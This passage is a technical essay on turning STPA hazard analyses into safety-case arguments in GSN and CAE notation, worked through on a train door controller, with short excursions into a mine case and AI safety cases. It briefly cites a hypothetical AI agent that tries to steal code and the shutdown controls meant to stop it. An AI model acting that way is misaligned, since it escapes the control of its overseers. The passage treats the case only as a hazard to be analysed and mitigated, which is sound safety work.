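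The limit in G17 is the product of the two figures below it (0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001). Both figures need substantial evidence. If sensors fail at a constant rate, supporting the figure in G23 with 95% confidence takes about 300 sensor-years without a failure. The manufacturer could collect these by running 600 sensors for six months. The figure in G24 depends on whether the faults that engineers introduce in the test resemble those that occur on real trains.

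Drawing the branch also reveals a gap in the published requirements. Req3 requires someone or something to monitor the sensor but does not specify what happens when the monitor finds a fault. Without Req4, the controller could log the fault and still close the door on the passenger.

Req2 and Req3 concern sensors that fail, but a working sensor can still miss a thin object such as a bag strap, and none of these goals covers that. The team would need another requirement for the smallest object the sensor must detect, and a test of it. Suppose the test shows reliable detection only for objects at least 30 mm thick. When evidence falls short, SCSC advises looking for more and, if there is none, rewording the claim to match what the evidence supports, then rewording every claim further up the branch that depends on it. G12 would then cover only objects at least 30 mm thick, and so would the goal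 for H1. The case would not cover a passenger's hand held flat. The operator might well refuse to accept that, and the team would then have to change the sensor.

For the lowest goals, SCSC recommends stating exactly what the evidence shows and citing the relevant section of a report instead of the whole report. It also notes that when several documents support one goal, readers may not be able to tell what each contributes, so the outline has one solution per goal. SCSC also warns against taking this too far and writing a goal for every individual test.

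### A level for control actions

Ahlbrecht and colleagues adapted the door pattern into a six-level pattern for their collision warning system. The context at each of levels 1 to 5 lists the items that the next level covers.

| Level | What the goals cover | List in the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All losses, in a single goal | Hazards |
| 2 | All hazards, in a single goal | Control actions and feedback |
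| 3 | One control action each | UCAs of that control action |
| 4 | One UCA each | Loss scenarios for that UCA |
| 5 | One loss scenario each | Mitigations for that scenario |
| 6 | One mitigation each, implemented and verified | (end of the branch) |

The new level, level 3, would contain four goals for the train door, one for each of the commands open, stop opening, close and stop closing. If the analysts had never examined "stop opening", its goal would have nothing beneath it. In Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's layout, which goes straight from hazards to a list of UCAs, a reviewer would have to sort the list by command to notice the omission.

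The pattern is weaker at level 2, where one goal covers all the hazards. If the evidence for the close command is bad, the diagram shows only that this shared goal has lost some of its support. A reviewer has to follow references back into the STPA to learn whether H1, H2 or H3 is affected. A better layout would combine the two patterns, with a goal for each hazard and beneath it a goal for each control action that can lead to that hazard.

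Ahlbrecht and colleagues' other change is to record each activity that supports an assumption, such as the peer review of the UCAs, as a GSN justification paired with that assumption. Someone has to carry out each activity. For example, the assumption that the team chose a suitable way to deal with the hazards comes with an instruction to follow and document a proven method of analysis, such as the one in the STPA handbook.

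The team records two judgements for each pair. It marks the assumption "justified" if the activity would be good enough to support it, and marks the justification "executed" once someone has done the work. In the collision warning example, the team had accepted peer review as a sufficient check on the list of UCAs, but nobody had done the review yet, so the modelling tool flagged an error. The distinction is useful because a planned review can otherwise look much like a completed one.

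The pairing departs from the GSN standard, as Ahlbrecht and colleagues acknowledge. In the standard, a justification only explains a goal or strategy, and the standard does not allow an arrow between an assumption and a justification. An engineer who knows only the standard could therefore read "peer review of the UCAs" as a reason for the strategy and never ask whether the review took place.

The standard has two ways to get the same result. One is to write the completeness claim as an ordinary goal with the review report as its solution, as step 5 of the loop suggests. The other is to add an assurance claim point, a small black square that refers the reader to a separate argument about how much confidence an element or link deserves. SCSC introduced it in the 2021 edition. A square on the context that lists the UCAs would point to an argument that the list is complete, and one on the arrow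 from a goal to its strategy would point to an argument that the sub-goals together are enough to support the goal. SCSC advises against putting one on an arrow below the strategy, where its meaning is ambiguous.

Claim points keep the main diagram small, which helps when a case has dozens of lists. But the main diagram can then look finished while the confidence arguments are missing. For lists near the top of the case, where one omission affects everything, an ordinary goal is safer because a reader cannot miss it.

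### Combining STPA with fault trees and failure modes

Few companies use STPA alone. Many have a fault tree analysis, which starts from an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Many also have a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the ways each part can fail and works up to the consequences. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) proposed a GSN pattern that works with all three methods. The paper criticized the arguments in existing safety cases as too abstract, for example because they cite a whole fault tree as a single piece of evidence.

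The pattern has three modules:

- **Module M** contains the top of the argument. It divides the hazards into single failures, which FMEA finds, and dangerous events at the level of the whole system, which fault trees and STPA find.
- **Module CR** (causal reasoning) follows the logic of one method and has a version for each. The STPA version starts from an accident and argues that design measures eliminate all the UCAs and hazards that lead to it.
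- **Module HC** (hazard countermeasures) takes one countermeasure and splits it into three goals: the team has identified the requirements for it, implemented them in the design and verified them.

Module HC fits under Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani's undeveloped goal. It separates three claims that G20 combines, and each can have its own evidence.

Combining STPA with a fault tree is most useful where a scenario involves a component failure. STPA can show that a failed sensor would leave a passenger in the path of the door, but it does not estimate how often sensors fail. A fault tree can provide that estimate for a goal such as G17. Ahlbrecht and colleagues also suggest using a fault tree or FMEA as a mitigation for scenarios in which a component fails.

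Gleirscher and Carlan also use a train door as their example, but they apply only fault trees and FMEA to it. One of their events is the train departing with open doors, which can happen if the optical encoder and the additional infrared sensors are all faulty. Their countermeasure is a redesign with more robust sensors. The STPA version of module CR therefore remains a diagram with blanks, and the paper does not show how to combine STPA and fault tree results for the same door. Combining them would mean sorting out some overlap, since a faulty sensor could appear in a loss scenario, a fault tree and the FMEA table.

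They tried an early version of the pattern in a practical course with 18 master's students. The students trained in all three methods and then worked in groups of three on an anti-lock braking system, an air traffic collision avoidance system and a train door. They devised safety measures, attended an extra tutorial on safety cases and wrote an argument. Four of the six groups could use the pattern directly.

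The trial is modest evidence that trained beginners can follow the pattern. It had no comparison group without the pattern, and Gleirscher and Carlan do not report whether the four arguments were good or what went wrong in the other two groups. They call the trial a preliminary evaluation and planned another with practitioners.

### A mine, and work since 2025

A case from a mine is closer to industrial practice. Castellanos Ardila, Punnekkat and colleagues, in *Arguing Operational Safety for Mixed Traffic in Underground Mining*, argue for the safety of a tunnel that driverless trucks share with vehicles driven by people. The mining company Boliden gave their approach a preliminary review. The hazard is a driverless machine too close to a manned vehicle, and the control action is an automatic stop command. They examine two ways in which it can be unsafe:

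| UCA | Safety requirement |
|---|---|
| The system does not give the stop command when a driverless machine is too close | The command is always available and operational |
| The system gives the stop command too late | The system gives the command within *t* milliseconds of detecting danger |

Unlike the door examples, this case includes a rule for how reliable a mitigation has to be. A European machinery standard grades control systems from a to e, with e the strictest. The grade depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. A collision could kill, manned vehicles enter the tunnel only a few times during operation, and a driver could hardly escape, so the stop command must meet grade d. The GSN case therefore includes goals for the hardware, including the sensors, processor and brakes, to meet that grade. Without such a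 rule, a team has to come up with its own justification for a figure like the 0.01 in Req2.

Castellanos Ardila and colleagues also divide the case into modules that different organisations can be responsible for. The truck manufacturer, for example, could be responsible for the module on collision avoidance. This is practical, but someone must still be responsible for any hazard that arises between two companies' equipment.

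They use the list of UCAs and requirements as evidence, whereas Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani use such lists as context. Both uses can be correct. The list is evidence for a claim about the analysis, such as "The team has analysed the hazards of the stop command sufficiently", but it can't be evidence that the stop command works.

Newer worked examples that go from STPA to GSN seem to be scarce. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) presents a GSN case for SimLingo, an AI driving system that can take instructions in words, but its goals come from a list of the system's functions. The list included rejecting unsafe instructions but not accepting safe ones. The case has a goal for both, because a car that refused safe instructions might not reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. STPA would have raised the same issue, because the analyst asks of every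 command what happens if the controller does not give it. Whether refusing safe instructions counted as a hazard would depend on whether the stakeholders had listed a failed journey as a loss.

*E-LENS* (2025), on the ethics of AI systems, includes loss of fairness among the losses that STPA can cover. In GSN, this loss would lead to a top goal about fairness. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) to Support Systematic Safety Assessments*, Zambou Zambou (2025) trained a language model to draft GSN cases from safety analyses.

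### Errors to watch for

**Strategies that only repeat the goal.** In the door case, the strategy under G1 reads "Accidents and Hazards using STPA are mitigated". This is a claim, nearly the same as G1, so it does not explain how the sub-goals support G1. "Argument over each hazard in list C1" would explain it. SCSC suggests removing all the strategies to test whether the argument still holds together. If a claim appears only in a strategy, it disappears in this test, and the writer learns that it had no support.

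A related error is to describe the engineers' work instead of the argument. Strategy S2, for example, is to reason over the control structure "to identify unsafe control actions", but the analysts already did that during STPA. In the safety case, they need to explain why dealing with those UCAs is enough.

Assumption A6 in the door case is that verifying the requirements for each scenario addresses all the causal factors. Because the case assumes this instead of arguing for it, the flaw in Req1 goes undetected, and no marker in the diagram would show that anything was missing. An assumption that contains "all", "every" or "complete" is usually a completeness claim and should be a goal.

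Ahlbrecht and colleagues' tool warns the user when a context has no entries. A UCA with no loss scenarios is unlikely, so an empty list probably means nobody has looked for them or someone forgot a link. The check takes little effort and is worth having, but a single entry is enough to pass it.

An incomplete list is harder to notice. In the door case, the contexts for UCAs, causal factors and requirements all end in an ellipsis. That is reasonable in a short paper, but in a real safety case the reviewer could not count the items and check that each has a goal. The context should cite the full list by document and version number, so that the reviewer can also tell whether the list has changed since the team wrote the goals.

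## Writing the case in Claims-Arguments-Evidence

CAE has no separate symbols for contexts, assumptions and justifications, so the argument node between a claim and its support has to contain more information than a GSN strategy. In the fuller version of CAE, every step is one of five standard types, called blocks, and generally has a side-claim that justifies inferring the parent claim from the sub-claims.

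Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014) derived the blocks in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* by studying the structure of real cases. *Assurance 2.0* keeps the same five blocks, partly to limit the mistakes writers can make. The descriptions below follow Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems that use machine learning. The door examples are invented, and each starts with a parent claim and then gives its support.

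| Block | What the writer does | Train door example | What the side-claim must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | From "The design prevents L2" to one claim per hazard | The parts together amount to the whole claim |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing | From the software on the train to the same software in a simulator | The two are equivalent in every way that matters to the claim |
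| Concretion | Gives a vague claim a precise meaning | From "H1 is acceptably unlikely" to "The probability of H1 is below 0.005 per door per year" | The precise claim captures what the stakeholders meant |
| Calculation | Computes or proves a value | From a limit on undetected sensor faults to limits on all sensor faults and on the share that a monitor misses | The formula applies to this system |
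| Evidence incorporation | Attaches evidence to a claim that it directly supports | From "No sensor failed in the test" to the test report | The evidence is genuine and concerns the right product |

The completeness claims in a case based on STPA are side-claims of decomposition blocks. But completeness alone doesn't justify a decomposition. In Rushby's examples, a team might show that software generates no runtime errors by showing this for each component, but it cannot show that an aircraft is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe. The side-claim therefore has to establish both that the list is complete and that the property carries over from the parts to the whole.

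*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines a CAE case for an AI system, allows a decomposition without a side-claim only if the sub-claims logically imply the parent. For example, a writer could split "The door never injures anyone" into one claim for when the train is moving and one for when it is not, because there is no third possibility. A split over a list from STPA still needs a side-claim, because the analysts may have missed an item.

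### Mylius's eight steps as blocks

Mylius sets out his CAE pattern in eight steps but names the type of argument for only three. He calls steps 2 and 4 "decomposition or enumeration", two names for the same block, and step 8 "evidence incorporation". The table adds the types for the other steps and gives the claim that each step should produce for the train door.

| Step | What Mylius does | Block | Resulting claim for the train door |
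|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States that the system is safe to deploy in a certain context | None (this is the top claim) | The door is safe on this metro line. |
| 2 | Breaks the claim down into losses | Concretion, then decomposition | None of the listed losses occurs. |
| 3 | States that each loss is prevented | None (these are the sub-claims from step 2) | No closing door hits a passenger. |
| 4 | Argues over the hazards for each loss | Decomposition | The door never closes on a person in the doorway. |
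| 5 | Argues that specific control actions prevent each hazard | Decomposition | The open command is never unsafe in a way that leads to H1. |
| 6 | Argues that each control action "could be unsafe in certain ways" | Decomposition, after rewriting | The controller gives the open command whenever a person is in the doorway. |
| 7 | Argues over the loss scenarios for each UCA | Decomposition, after rewriting | No undetected sensor fault causes the controller to withhold the open command. |
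| 8 | Shows that mitigations are in place or requirements met | Substitution, then evidence incorporation | The fitted sensor meets Req2. |

Step 2 needs a concretion first because the writer must define "safe" as "free of these losses" before splitting the claim by loss. The concretion's side-claim is that the stakeholders agree with this definition.

Steps 6 and 7 need rewriting because UCAs and loss scenarios are reasons to doubt the claim above them. Some UCAs lack the information needed to rewrite them as testable claims. For example, one UCA in Mylius's analysis of an AI company is that the safeguards team delays shutting down an AI agent after it tries to steal code. The opposite, "The team does not delay", is too vague to test. "The team shuts down the agent within ten minutes of the attempt" is testable, but someone has to justify the ten-minute limit.

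The same example shows why step 8 needs a substitution. In one of Mylius's loss scenarios, the team delays because the company wants to finish urgent research, and security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown. The company could respond with a policy that gives them this authority. If the writer used only evidence incorporation, they would just attach the policy document. That document shows only that the staff have the authority, and the scenario will still occur if nobody dares to use it. The substitution from "the mitigation is in place" to "the scenario does not occur" is therefore a separate step, and its side-claim needs its own support, perhaps from unannounced drills during busy weeks.

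Mylius expects his pattern to build confidence that a case has missed no causal factors. The eight steps alone can provide little of that confidence, because none of them includes a claim that a list is complete, and labelling each step with a block does not add one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which classifies the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases, similarly notes that classification alone does not show how to assemble them into a working case.

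### Splitting a claim by hazard

Adelard's list of decompositions, as Rushby paraphrases it, covers splits by component, architecture, property, environment, function, mode, configuration and phase of life. Rushby calls the lack of a split by hazard a "surprising absence", since splitting by hazard is one of the most common ways to structure a safety argument. He suggests Adelard may count it as a split by environment, because Adelard mentions dividing an argument by the kinds of threat the environment poses.

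This works for hazards that come from outside, such as lightning or ice, but it does not work well for STPA, where a hazard is a state of the system. In a split by environment, each item is a situation the system will meet and has to handle safely. Rushby's example is an aircraft on the ground, in the air, and in transition. H1, the door closing on a person, is a state that should never arise, so it makes little sense to claim the door is safe in it.

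A split by property fits better. Adelard's example divides security into confidentiality, integrity and availability, so a system is secure if it has all three. In the same way, "free of hazards" divides into "free of H1", "free of H2" and "free of H3".

The choice of split determines the side-claim. For a split by environment, the writer has to show that the list covers every setting in which the train will run, and a route survey might be good evidence. For a split by hazard, the writer has to show that the list contains every state of the door that can lead to a loss, and a route survey would provide little evidence of that.

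The quality of the hazard analysis is the main support for a hazard side-claim. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for this part of a case includes claims that the process was appropriate and that it identified all relevant scenarios and all potential controls. It also covers the qualifications and experience of the people involved. A certificate of compliance with J3307 would support the claim that the process was appropriate, but not the claim that it identified all relevant scenarios.

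### The train door branch in CAE

The branch below covers the same ground as the GSN version: H1, UCA1, two causal factors and the requirements that address them. The hazard, the UCA, the causal factors and Req1 to Req3 come from Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani. The other figures and the documents are invented. Req1a is the corrected form of Req1, and here both Req1a and UCA1 concern only a stationary train. Each label in square brackets refers to a side-claim; the W stands for "warrant", an older name for a side-claim.

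```
C1  The probability that the door closes on a person in the doorway (H1)
    is below 0.005 per door per year.
  Calculation: add the two limits below  [W1]
  C2  The probability of UCA1 is below 0.001 per door per year.
    Decomposition by causal factor  [W2]
    C3  No missing rule in the control software causes UCA1.  (CF1)
      Substitution: from the right rules to Req1a  [W3]
      C4  The software on the train meets Req1a.
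        Substitution: from the train to the simulator  [W4]
        C5  In the simulator, the software gave the open command
            in all 9 states that Req1a covers.
          Evidence incorporation  [W5]
          E1  Simulator test report, section 4
    C6  The probability that an undetected sensor fault causes UCA1
        is below 0.001 per door per year.  (CF2)
      Calculation: 0.01 x 0.1 = 0.001  [W6]
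      C7  The fitted sensor's probability of failure is below
          0.01 per year.  (Req2)
      C8  The monitor misses at most 1 in 10 sensor faults.  (Req3)
        Substitution: from faults in service to faults in a test  [W7]
        C9  The monitor reported all 29 faults that engineers introduced.
          Evidence incorporation  [W8]
          E2  Fault injection report
  C10  All other listed causes of H1 together have a probability
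       below 0.004 per door per year.  (no support yet)
```

The addition under C1 does not require the causes to be independent, because the probability that at least one occurs is never more than the sum of their probabilities.

| Side-claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| W1: The list of causes of H1 is complete, including causes in which every command is safe. | The STPA, with an independent review of its control structure |
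| W2: Missing software rules and undetected sensor faults are the only ways UCA1 can occur. | A full list of loss scenarios, checked against incident records and by the people who maintain the doors |
| W3: Req1a orders the open command in every state that needs it and in no state where it is dangerous. | A check of every combination of values in the process model |
| W4: The train runs the tested software version, and its hardware behaves like the simulator. | The release record, and a few of the same tests on a real train |
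| W5: The test report is accurate, and the program that marked each test as a pass or a failure was right. | The raw test logs, and a check of the expected results against Req1a |
| W6: Whenever the monitor catches a fault, the controller treats the doorway as occupied before the door next closes (Req4). A yearly inspection finds every fault that the monitor misses. | Simulator test report, section 6, with timings for the monitor; maintenance records |
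| W7: The introduced faults were a random sample of the faults that sensors have in service. | Repair records from trains in service |
| W8: The report includes every fault that the engineers introduced, and they tested the same monitor that is on the train. | The test log and the release record |

W2 has no support yet. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani leave the third entry in their list of causal factors blank, and UCA1 could also occur if a working sensor missed a thin object.

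W3 is currently false. It follows a pattern from Bloomfield and colleagues, who replace a claim that a system has some property with a claim that it meets its requirements. In this pattern, the side-claim is that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. Meeting Req1a no longer means opening the door of a moving train, but Req1a is not complete.

The gap comes from the value "unknown", which Thomas's process model allows for the door's position, whether someone is in the doorway, and whether the train is moving. Someone could be caught in a partly open door on a stationary train whenever each of these three variables has either its dangerous value or "unknown". These 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations can each occur with any of the 9 combinations of platform position and emergency signal, which gives 8 × 9 = 72 states, of which Req1a covers 9.

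Req4 covers another 9 if a reported sensor fault appears in the process model as an unknown doorway. In the remaining 54, the process model does not show the door's position, whether the train is moving, or both. A rule that always opens the door in these states would be dangerous, because the train might be at full speed. The engineers could add a second source of speed information, or have the train brake and open the doors only after it has certainly stopped. Either way they need a new requirement, which the nine successful simulator tests did not reveal.

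Testers call the marking program in W5 an oracle. *Assurance 2.0* describes a team that validated its oracle against the previous version of a system, whose requirements had since changed a little. The old validation does not support using the oracle for whatever changed. An oracle written for the original Req1 would correctly mark the nine states in C5. But it would fail correct software for keeping the door shut on a moving train, so the team could not reuse it in the branch for H2.

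W6 includes a yearly inspection because an undetected fault carries over into the next year. Without inspections, the probability that a door in its tenth year of service contains such a fault could be close to 0.01, ten times the limit in C6.

The number 29 in C9 comes from the same kind of reasoning the team needs for the sensor. If the monitor missed exactly 1 in 10 faults, the probability of it catching all 29 would be 0.9^29, or about 5%. Catching all 29 therefore supports C8 with 95% confidence, provided W7 is true.

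### What the sensor test measured and what it means

C7, the claim for Req2, still needs evidence. The manufacturer's reliability report can provide it in two steps, which *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) recommends over attaching evidence directly to the claim. First, evidence incorporation links the report to a *measured claim*, which states what the evidence is. A substitution then links the measured claim to a *useful claim*, which states what the evidence means.

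*Assurance 2.0* shows why this helps with an example based on the testing of nuclear systems. An analyst first uses a test report as direct evidence that a system is reliable. When she separates the two steps, the measured claim becomes "Passed N tests". She then notices that even an unreliable system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. She strengthens the claim to N successive demands without a failure and no other failures, and then has to check whether the report supports it.

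The sensor test has the same problem. "600 sensors ran for six months without a failure" could be true even if the test started with 620 sensors and dropped the 20 that failed, so the measured claim has to be worded to rule this out.

```
C7  The fitted sensor's probability of failure is below 0.01 per year,
    with 95% confidence.  (useful claim)
  Substitution: from the fitted sensor to the tested sensors  [W9]
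  C11  All 600 sensors that started the test ran for six months,
       and none of them failed.  (measured claim)
    Evidence incorporation  [W10]
    E3  Sensor reliability report, section 2
```

W10 is that the report accurately records the whole test. The manufacturer's test log and an auditor's visit could support W10, and the auditor would not need to know anything about trains.

The step from C11 to C7 is statistical. If sensors fail at a constant rate of r per year, the probability of seeing no failures in the test's 300 sensor-years is

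```
P(no failures) = e^(-300r)
```

For r = 0.01 this is e^(-3), or about 0.05. A sensor that only just missed the requirement would pass such a test about one time in twenty, which is what "95% confidence" means here.

The result is sensitive to a single failure. If one of the 600 sensors had failed, 99.8% would still have passed, but the highest failure rate consistent with the test at 95% confidence would have risen from 0.010 to about 0.016 per year. The test would then no longer support Req2.

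W9 has to justify using these numbers for the sensors on the train. It has at least four parts, and each needs its own evidence:

- Sensors fail at a constant rate. A six-month test says nothing about wear in the fifth year, so the team needs data from older sensors or a rule to replace them early.
- The tested sensors are the same model as the fitted ones, from the same production process. Purchase and production records could show this.
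- The test conditions were at least as harsh as those on the train. The team could compare them with measurements of heat, dust and vibration at the door.
- The test would have revealed every kind of failure that matters. A sensor that still sends a signal but no longer detects a person has failed, and a test that checks only for a signal would count it as working.

Many of the serious doubts about the sensor are in this list but not in the report. If the writer attaches the report directly to C7, a reviewer who confirms that the report is genuine can easily think she has checked the claim.

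The case also has to account for the 95% confidence level in the claim further up, C6. C7 and C8 each have a 5% chance of error, so the team can be only 90% confident in C6 on this evidence, even if all the side-claims are true. Someone has to decide whether 90% confidence is enough.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies these blocks to a hypothetical case that an AI system poses no risk of harm from novel cyberattacks. One item of evidence is a successful test of an emergency procedure for taking down dangerous systems. The paper attaches a side-claim to the evidence incorporation step, stating that the test represents real-world conditions. This side-claim would fit better one step higher, in a substitution, because the record of a test can be accurate even if the test did not resemble a real emergency.

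### Mistakes in side-claims, sub-claims and evidence

Bloomfield and colleagues say they often omit side-claims for conciseness when outlining a case, but that a real application would need to state and justify them. Omitting them is reasonable in a set of templates, but engineers copy published diagrams. The door branch has 11 claims and 10 side-claims, so a version without side-claims would be about half the size and would look finished apart from C10. It would also omit the false claim W3 and the only prompt to consider the 54 states. A team that needs a compact diagram can keep the side-claim labels in the diagram and put their text in a table.

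Sub-claims can also be too weak to establish their parent claim. Rushby gives the example of a system that has to respond within 10 milliseconds and has three parts with limits of 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. The limits add up to 9, which seems to leave a millisecond to spare. But if passing messages between the parts takes 2 milliseconds, the system takes up to 11, and the parent claim can be false while all three sub-claims are true. The side-claim therefore has to cover the connections between the parts.

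The GSN version of the door branch has a different kind of mismatch. Its goal for UCA1 is that the controller gives the open command *whenever* a person is in the doorway, but a goal beneath it allows an undetected sensor fault with a probability of up to 0.001 per door per year. No side-claim can reconcile the two, because even a small probability of failure means the controller might not give the command. C1 and C2 therefore both have numerical limits. A reviewer can look for such mismatches by assuming that every sub-claim and side-claim is true, then trying to describe an event that would still make the parent claim false.

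The third mistake is to attach evidence to a claim that is broader than the evidence. According to Rushby, CAE permits a direct link from evidence to a claim but discourages it. In the simplest door fragment, a door reversal test report supports the claim "The door reopens if it closes on a person", which no test report can establish. At most, the report might record that one new door, at room temperature, reopened in all 200 tests with a block 30 mm thick. If the writer uses that result as the measured claim, they have to explain in a side-claim why it also holds for a ten-year-old door closing on someone's sleeve in cold weather.

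## Choosing between the two notations

The GSN and CAE branches for the train door contain mostly the same claims, because both come from the same STPA. They differ in where the writer puts the lists, the control structure and the reasons for trusting each step.

| STPA output | GSN | CAE |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Context for the list, one goal per loss | Concretion that defines "safe" as free of the listed losses, then one claim per loss |
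| Hazards | Context for the list, one goal per hazard | Decomposition, one claim per hazard |
| Control structure | Context | No element of its own; it supports a side-claim |
| Control actions | One goal each | One claim each |
| UCAs | Context for the list, one goal per UCA | Decomposition, one claim per UCA |
| Loss scenarios | Context for the list, one goal per scenario | Decomposition, one claim per scenario |
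| Requirements and other mitigations | One goal each | One claim each, joined to the scenario by a substitution |
| References in square brackets | SupportedBy arrows | Links from sub-claim to claim |
| (Not from STPA) Claim that a list is complete | Goal, assumption or assurance claim point | Side-claim |
| (Not from STPA) Test reports and records | Solution | Evidence |

CAE's main advantage is that its blocks make it harder to skip a doubtful step in the argument. GSN's advantages are published patterns for STPA and more ready-made support for reuse. A careful team can get much of either notation's benefit while using the other.

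### Reasons for each step

Nine of the ten side-claims in the CAE branch concern the part of the argument that both branches cover. Of these nine, the GSN branch includes only one in full, as the goal that the list of loss scenarios is complete. It omits six and includes the other two in part. For example, it has a goal that the train runs the same software version as the simulator, but no goal that the train's hardware behaves like the simulator.

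The most serious omission from the GSN branch is the claim that Req1a is the right rule. An arrow leads directly from "No missing rule in the control software causes UCA1" to "The software on the train meets Req1a", and nothing prompts anyone to look for the 54 states that neither Req1a nor Req4 covers. In CAE, the substitution block required a side-claim, and trying to support that claim revealed the gap. This is only one example, and the comparison is not fair because the CAE branch came second and benefited from the work on the GSN branch.

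GSN's rules allow all six missing claims but do not require them. According to SCSC, an author who draws an arrow from a goal to its sub-goals is already claiming that the sub-goals are enough to establish the goal, with or without a strategy in between. The author can therefore leave out the reason.

CAE's rules are hardly stricter than GSN's, because only the fuller version of CAE, which uses blocks, requires side-claims. A team that draws only claims and evidence gets none of the benefit of side-claims.

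Ahlbrecht and colleagues' paired assumptions and justifications serve much of the purpose of a side-claim in GSN. However, a side-claim can have its own sub-claims, for instance that the reviewers were independent and had seen the door's maintenance records. A justification marked "executed" shows only that a review took place, and the reviewers may have missed the same scenario as the analysts.

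Standard GSN has a closer equivalent, the away goal, which repeats a goal that the team argues for in another module. SCSC allows an away goal in place of a justification when the reason for a goal or strategy needs a longer explanation. In the door case, a module on the hazard analysis could contain the goal that the scenario list is complete, with its own evidence, and the strategy over scenarios could refer to that goal through an away goal.

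Neither notation makes a completeness claim easier to support. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* roughly ranks arguments by merit, with deterministic ones such as formal proof first, followed by statistical ones, reviews, and indirect ones such as evidence that staff were competent or followed a process. The claim that the analysts found every loss scenario will usually rest on reviews and indirect evidence, which rank below the statistical argument for the sensor's failure rate. The ministry also warns that either kind of diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour, because it is harder to spot what an argument omits than to check what it contains.

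### Where the lists and the control structure go

A GSN context applies to the whole branch beneath it, so the writer needs to attach the control structure only once. If engineers later add a second door controller, the team can start from that context and check every goal below it.

In the CAE branch, the control structure and the list of scenarios appear only as support for side-claims. This is logical, because they are evidence about the quality of the analysis. But a reviewer checking that every scenario has a claim must look for the list in a separate table. The simplest remedy is to name the list in the argument node, for example "Decomposition over the loss scenarios in list C5, version 2".

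CAE also has a hexagon labelled "Other". In the Object Management Group's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, a standard covering both notations, the hexagon holds constraints, explanations and context that help the reader but are not part of the logical argument. The hexagon is suitable for a diagram of the control structure, but not for the claim that the diagram is correct.

GSN contexts can also hide that claim. Selviandro (2021), in *Metamodel-Driven Development of an Assurance Case Notation*, cites criticism that the meaning of a context is ambiguous. SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* distinguishes contexts that explain something from contexts that refer to a document. A context labelled "Control structure, version 4" looks like a reference to a document, but some readers may take it to mean that version 4 matches the train. The whole STPA depends on that match, so it should be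 stated as a goal and supported by evidence.

### Patterns and modules

The two STPA patterns, one by Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani and the other by Ahlbrecht and colleagues, are written in GSN, as is Gleirscher and Carlan's pattern for several hazard analysis methods. A team using CAE can draw on general-purpose templates and Mylius's eight steps, though the steps need rewriting before use.

GSN has standard symbols for patterns. A solid ball on an arrow means "repeat this", a hollow ball means "optional", and a solid diamond means "choose some of these". A pattern for a sensor fault could use the diamond to offer a choice between a second sensor, a monitor and early replacement. SCSC also expects each pattern to include a written description of when it applies, what work remains after using it and which mistakes to avoid.

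Modules help when several branches depend on the same claim. A sensor that misses a person can cause the controller to withhold the open command or to close the door on someone. The team can argue for the sensor's reliability once, in its own module, and refer to that argument in both branches with an away goal. With each reference, the team also asserts that the branch's context is consistent with the module's. If the sensor argument assumes a yearly inspection, the train's operator must carry one out. If the team has not yet chosen a supplier, it can mark the goal for a later "contract" module to connect to the supplier's argument.

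Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, also say that GSN supports modules and patterns better than CAE does. They describe themselves as the originators of GSN, but the detailed rules in the GSN standard support their comparison.

CAE blocks allow a different kind of reuse because they are patterns for single steps. The writer can use each side-claim to see what to check again in the new setting. This is a useful safeguard, since copying a whole branch also copies its mistakes. For example, a team that starts from the published GSN door branch inherits the assumption that identifying and elaborating scenarios mitigates a UCA.

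Sharing elements also makes a case harder to check by machine. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that industry values CAE for its simplicity and traceability, while GSN checkers have to handle shared elements, cycles and drawing conventions that vary between organisations. The GSN standard forbids cycles, so any cycle a checker finds is an error in the case.

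### Recording doubt

A writer who wants a system approved tends to look for evidence in its favour. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. A notation should therefore give reviewers somewhere to record objections.

In 2019, Wei and colleagues wrote that neither GSN nor CAE had a specific means of expressing counter-arguments. The 2021 edition of the GSN standard added one, the dialectic extension. A reviewer draws a dashed "challenges" arrow from a goal or solution to any element or arrow in the argument. If the challenge succeeds, the team marks its target as defeated with a cross.

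SCSC warns reviewers to choose carefully which part of the safety case they challenge. Suppose a maintenance crew finds that a working sensor did not detect a bag strap. The analysts did not list the strap as a cause, so the challenge belongs on the goal that the list of scenarios is complete. The sensor reliability report may be entirely accurate, because the sensor did not fail.

For the 54 uncovered states, a GSN reviewer would have to notice that the arrow between the goal about missing rules and the goal about Req1a represents a claim before she could challenge it. In CAE, that claim is written out as side-claim W3, so she can disagree with it directly.

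*Assurance 2.0* adds to CAE defeaters, counterclaims, and countercases that argue for the opposite of the top claim. These are more elaborate than GSN's dashed arrow and cross, but a team using basic CAE would have to adopt them separately.

The software company BlackBerry QNX found GSN limiting in its own safety cases. According to the company's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, it prepared a GSN version because external auditors expected one. To convince its own safety engineers, it prepared a second version as a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of probabilities that let them express doubt and give some sub-arguments more weight than others. The company later extended GSN with a method that argues by eliminating reasons for doubt. Keeping two versions of one case consistent takes a lot of work, so a team should decide early how it will record doubt.

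### Moving a case between notations

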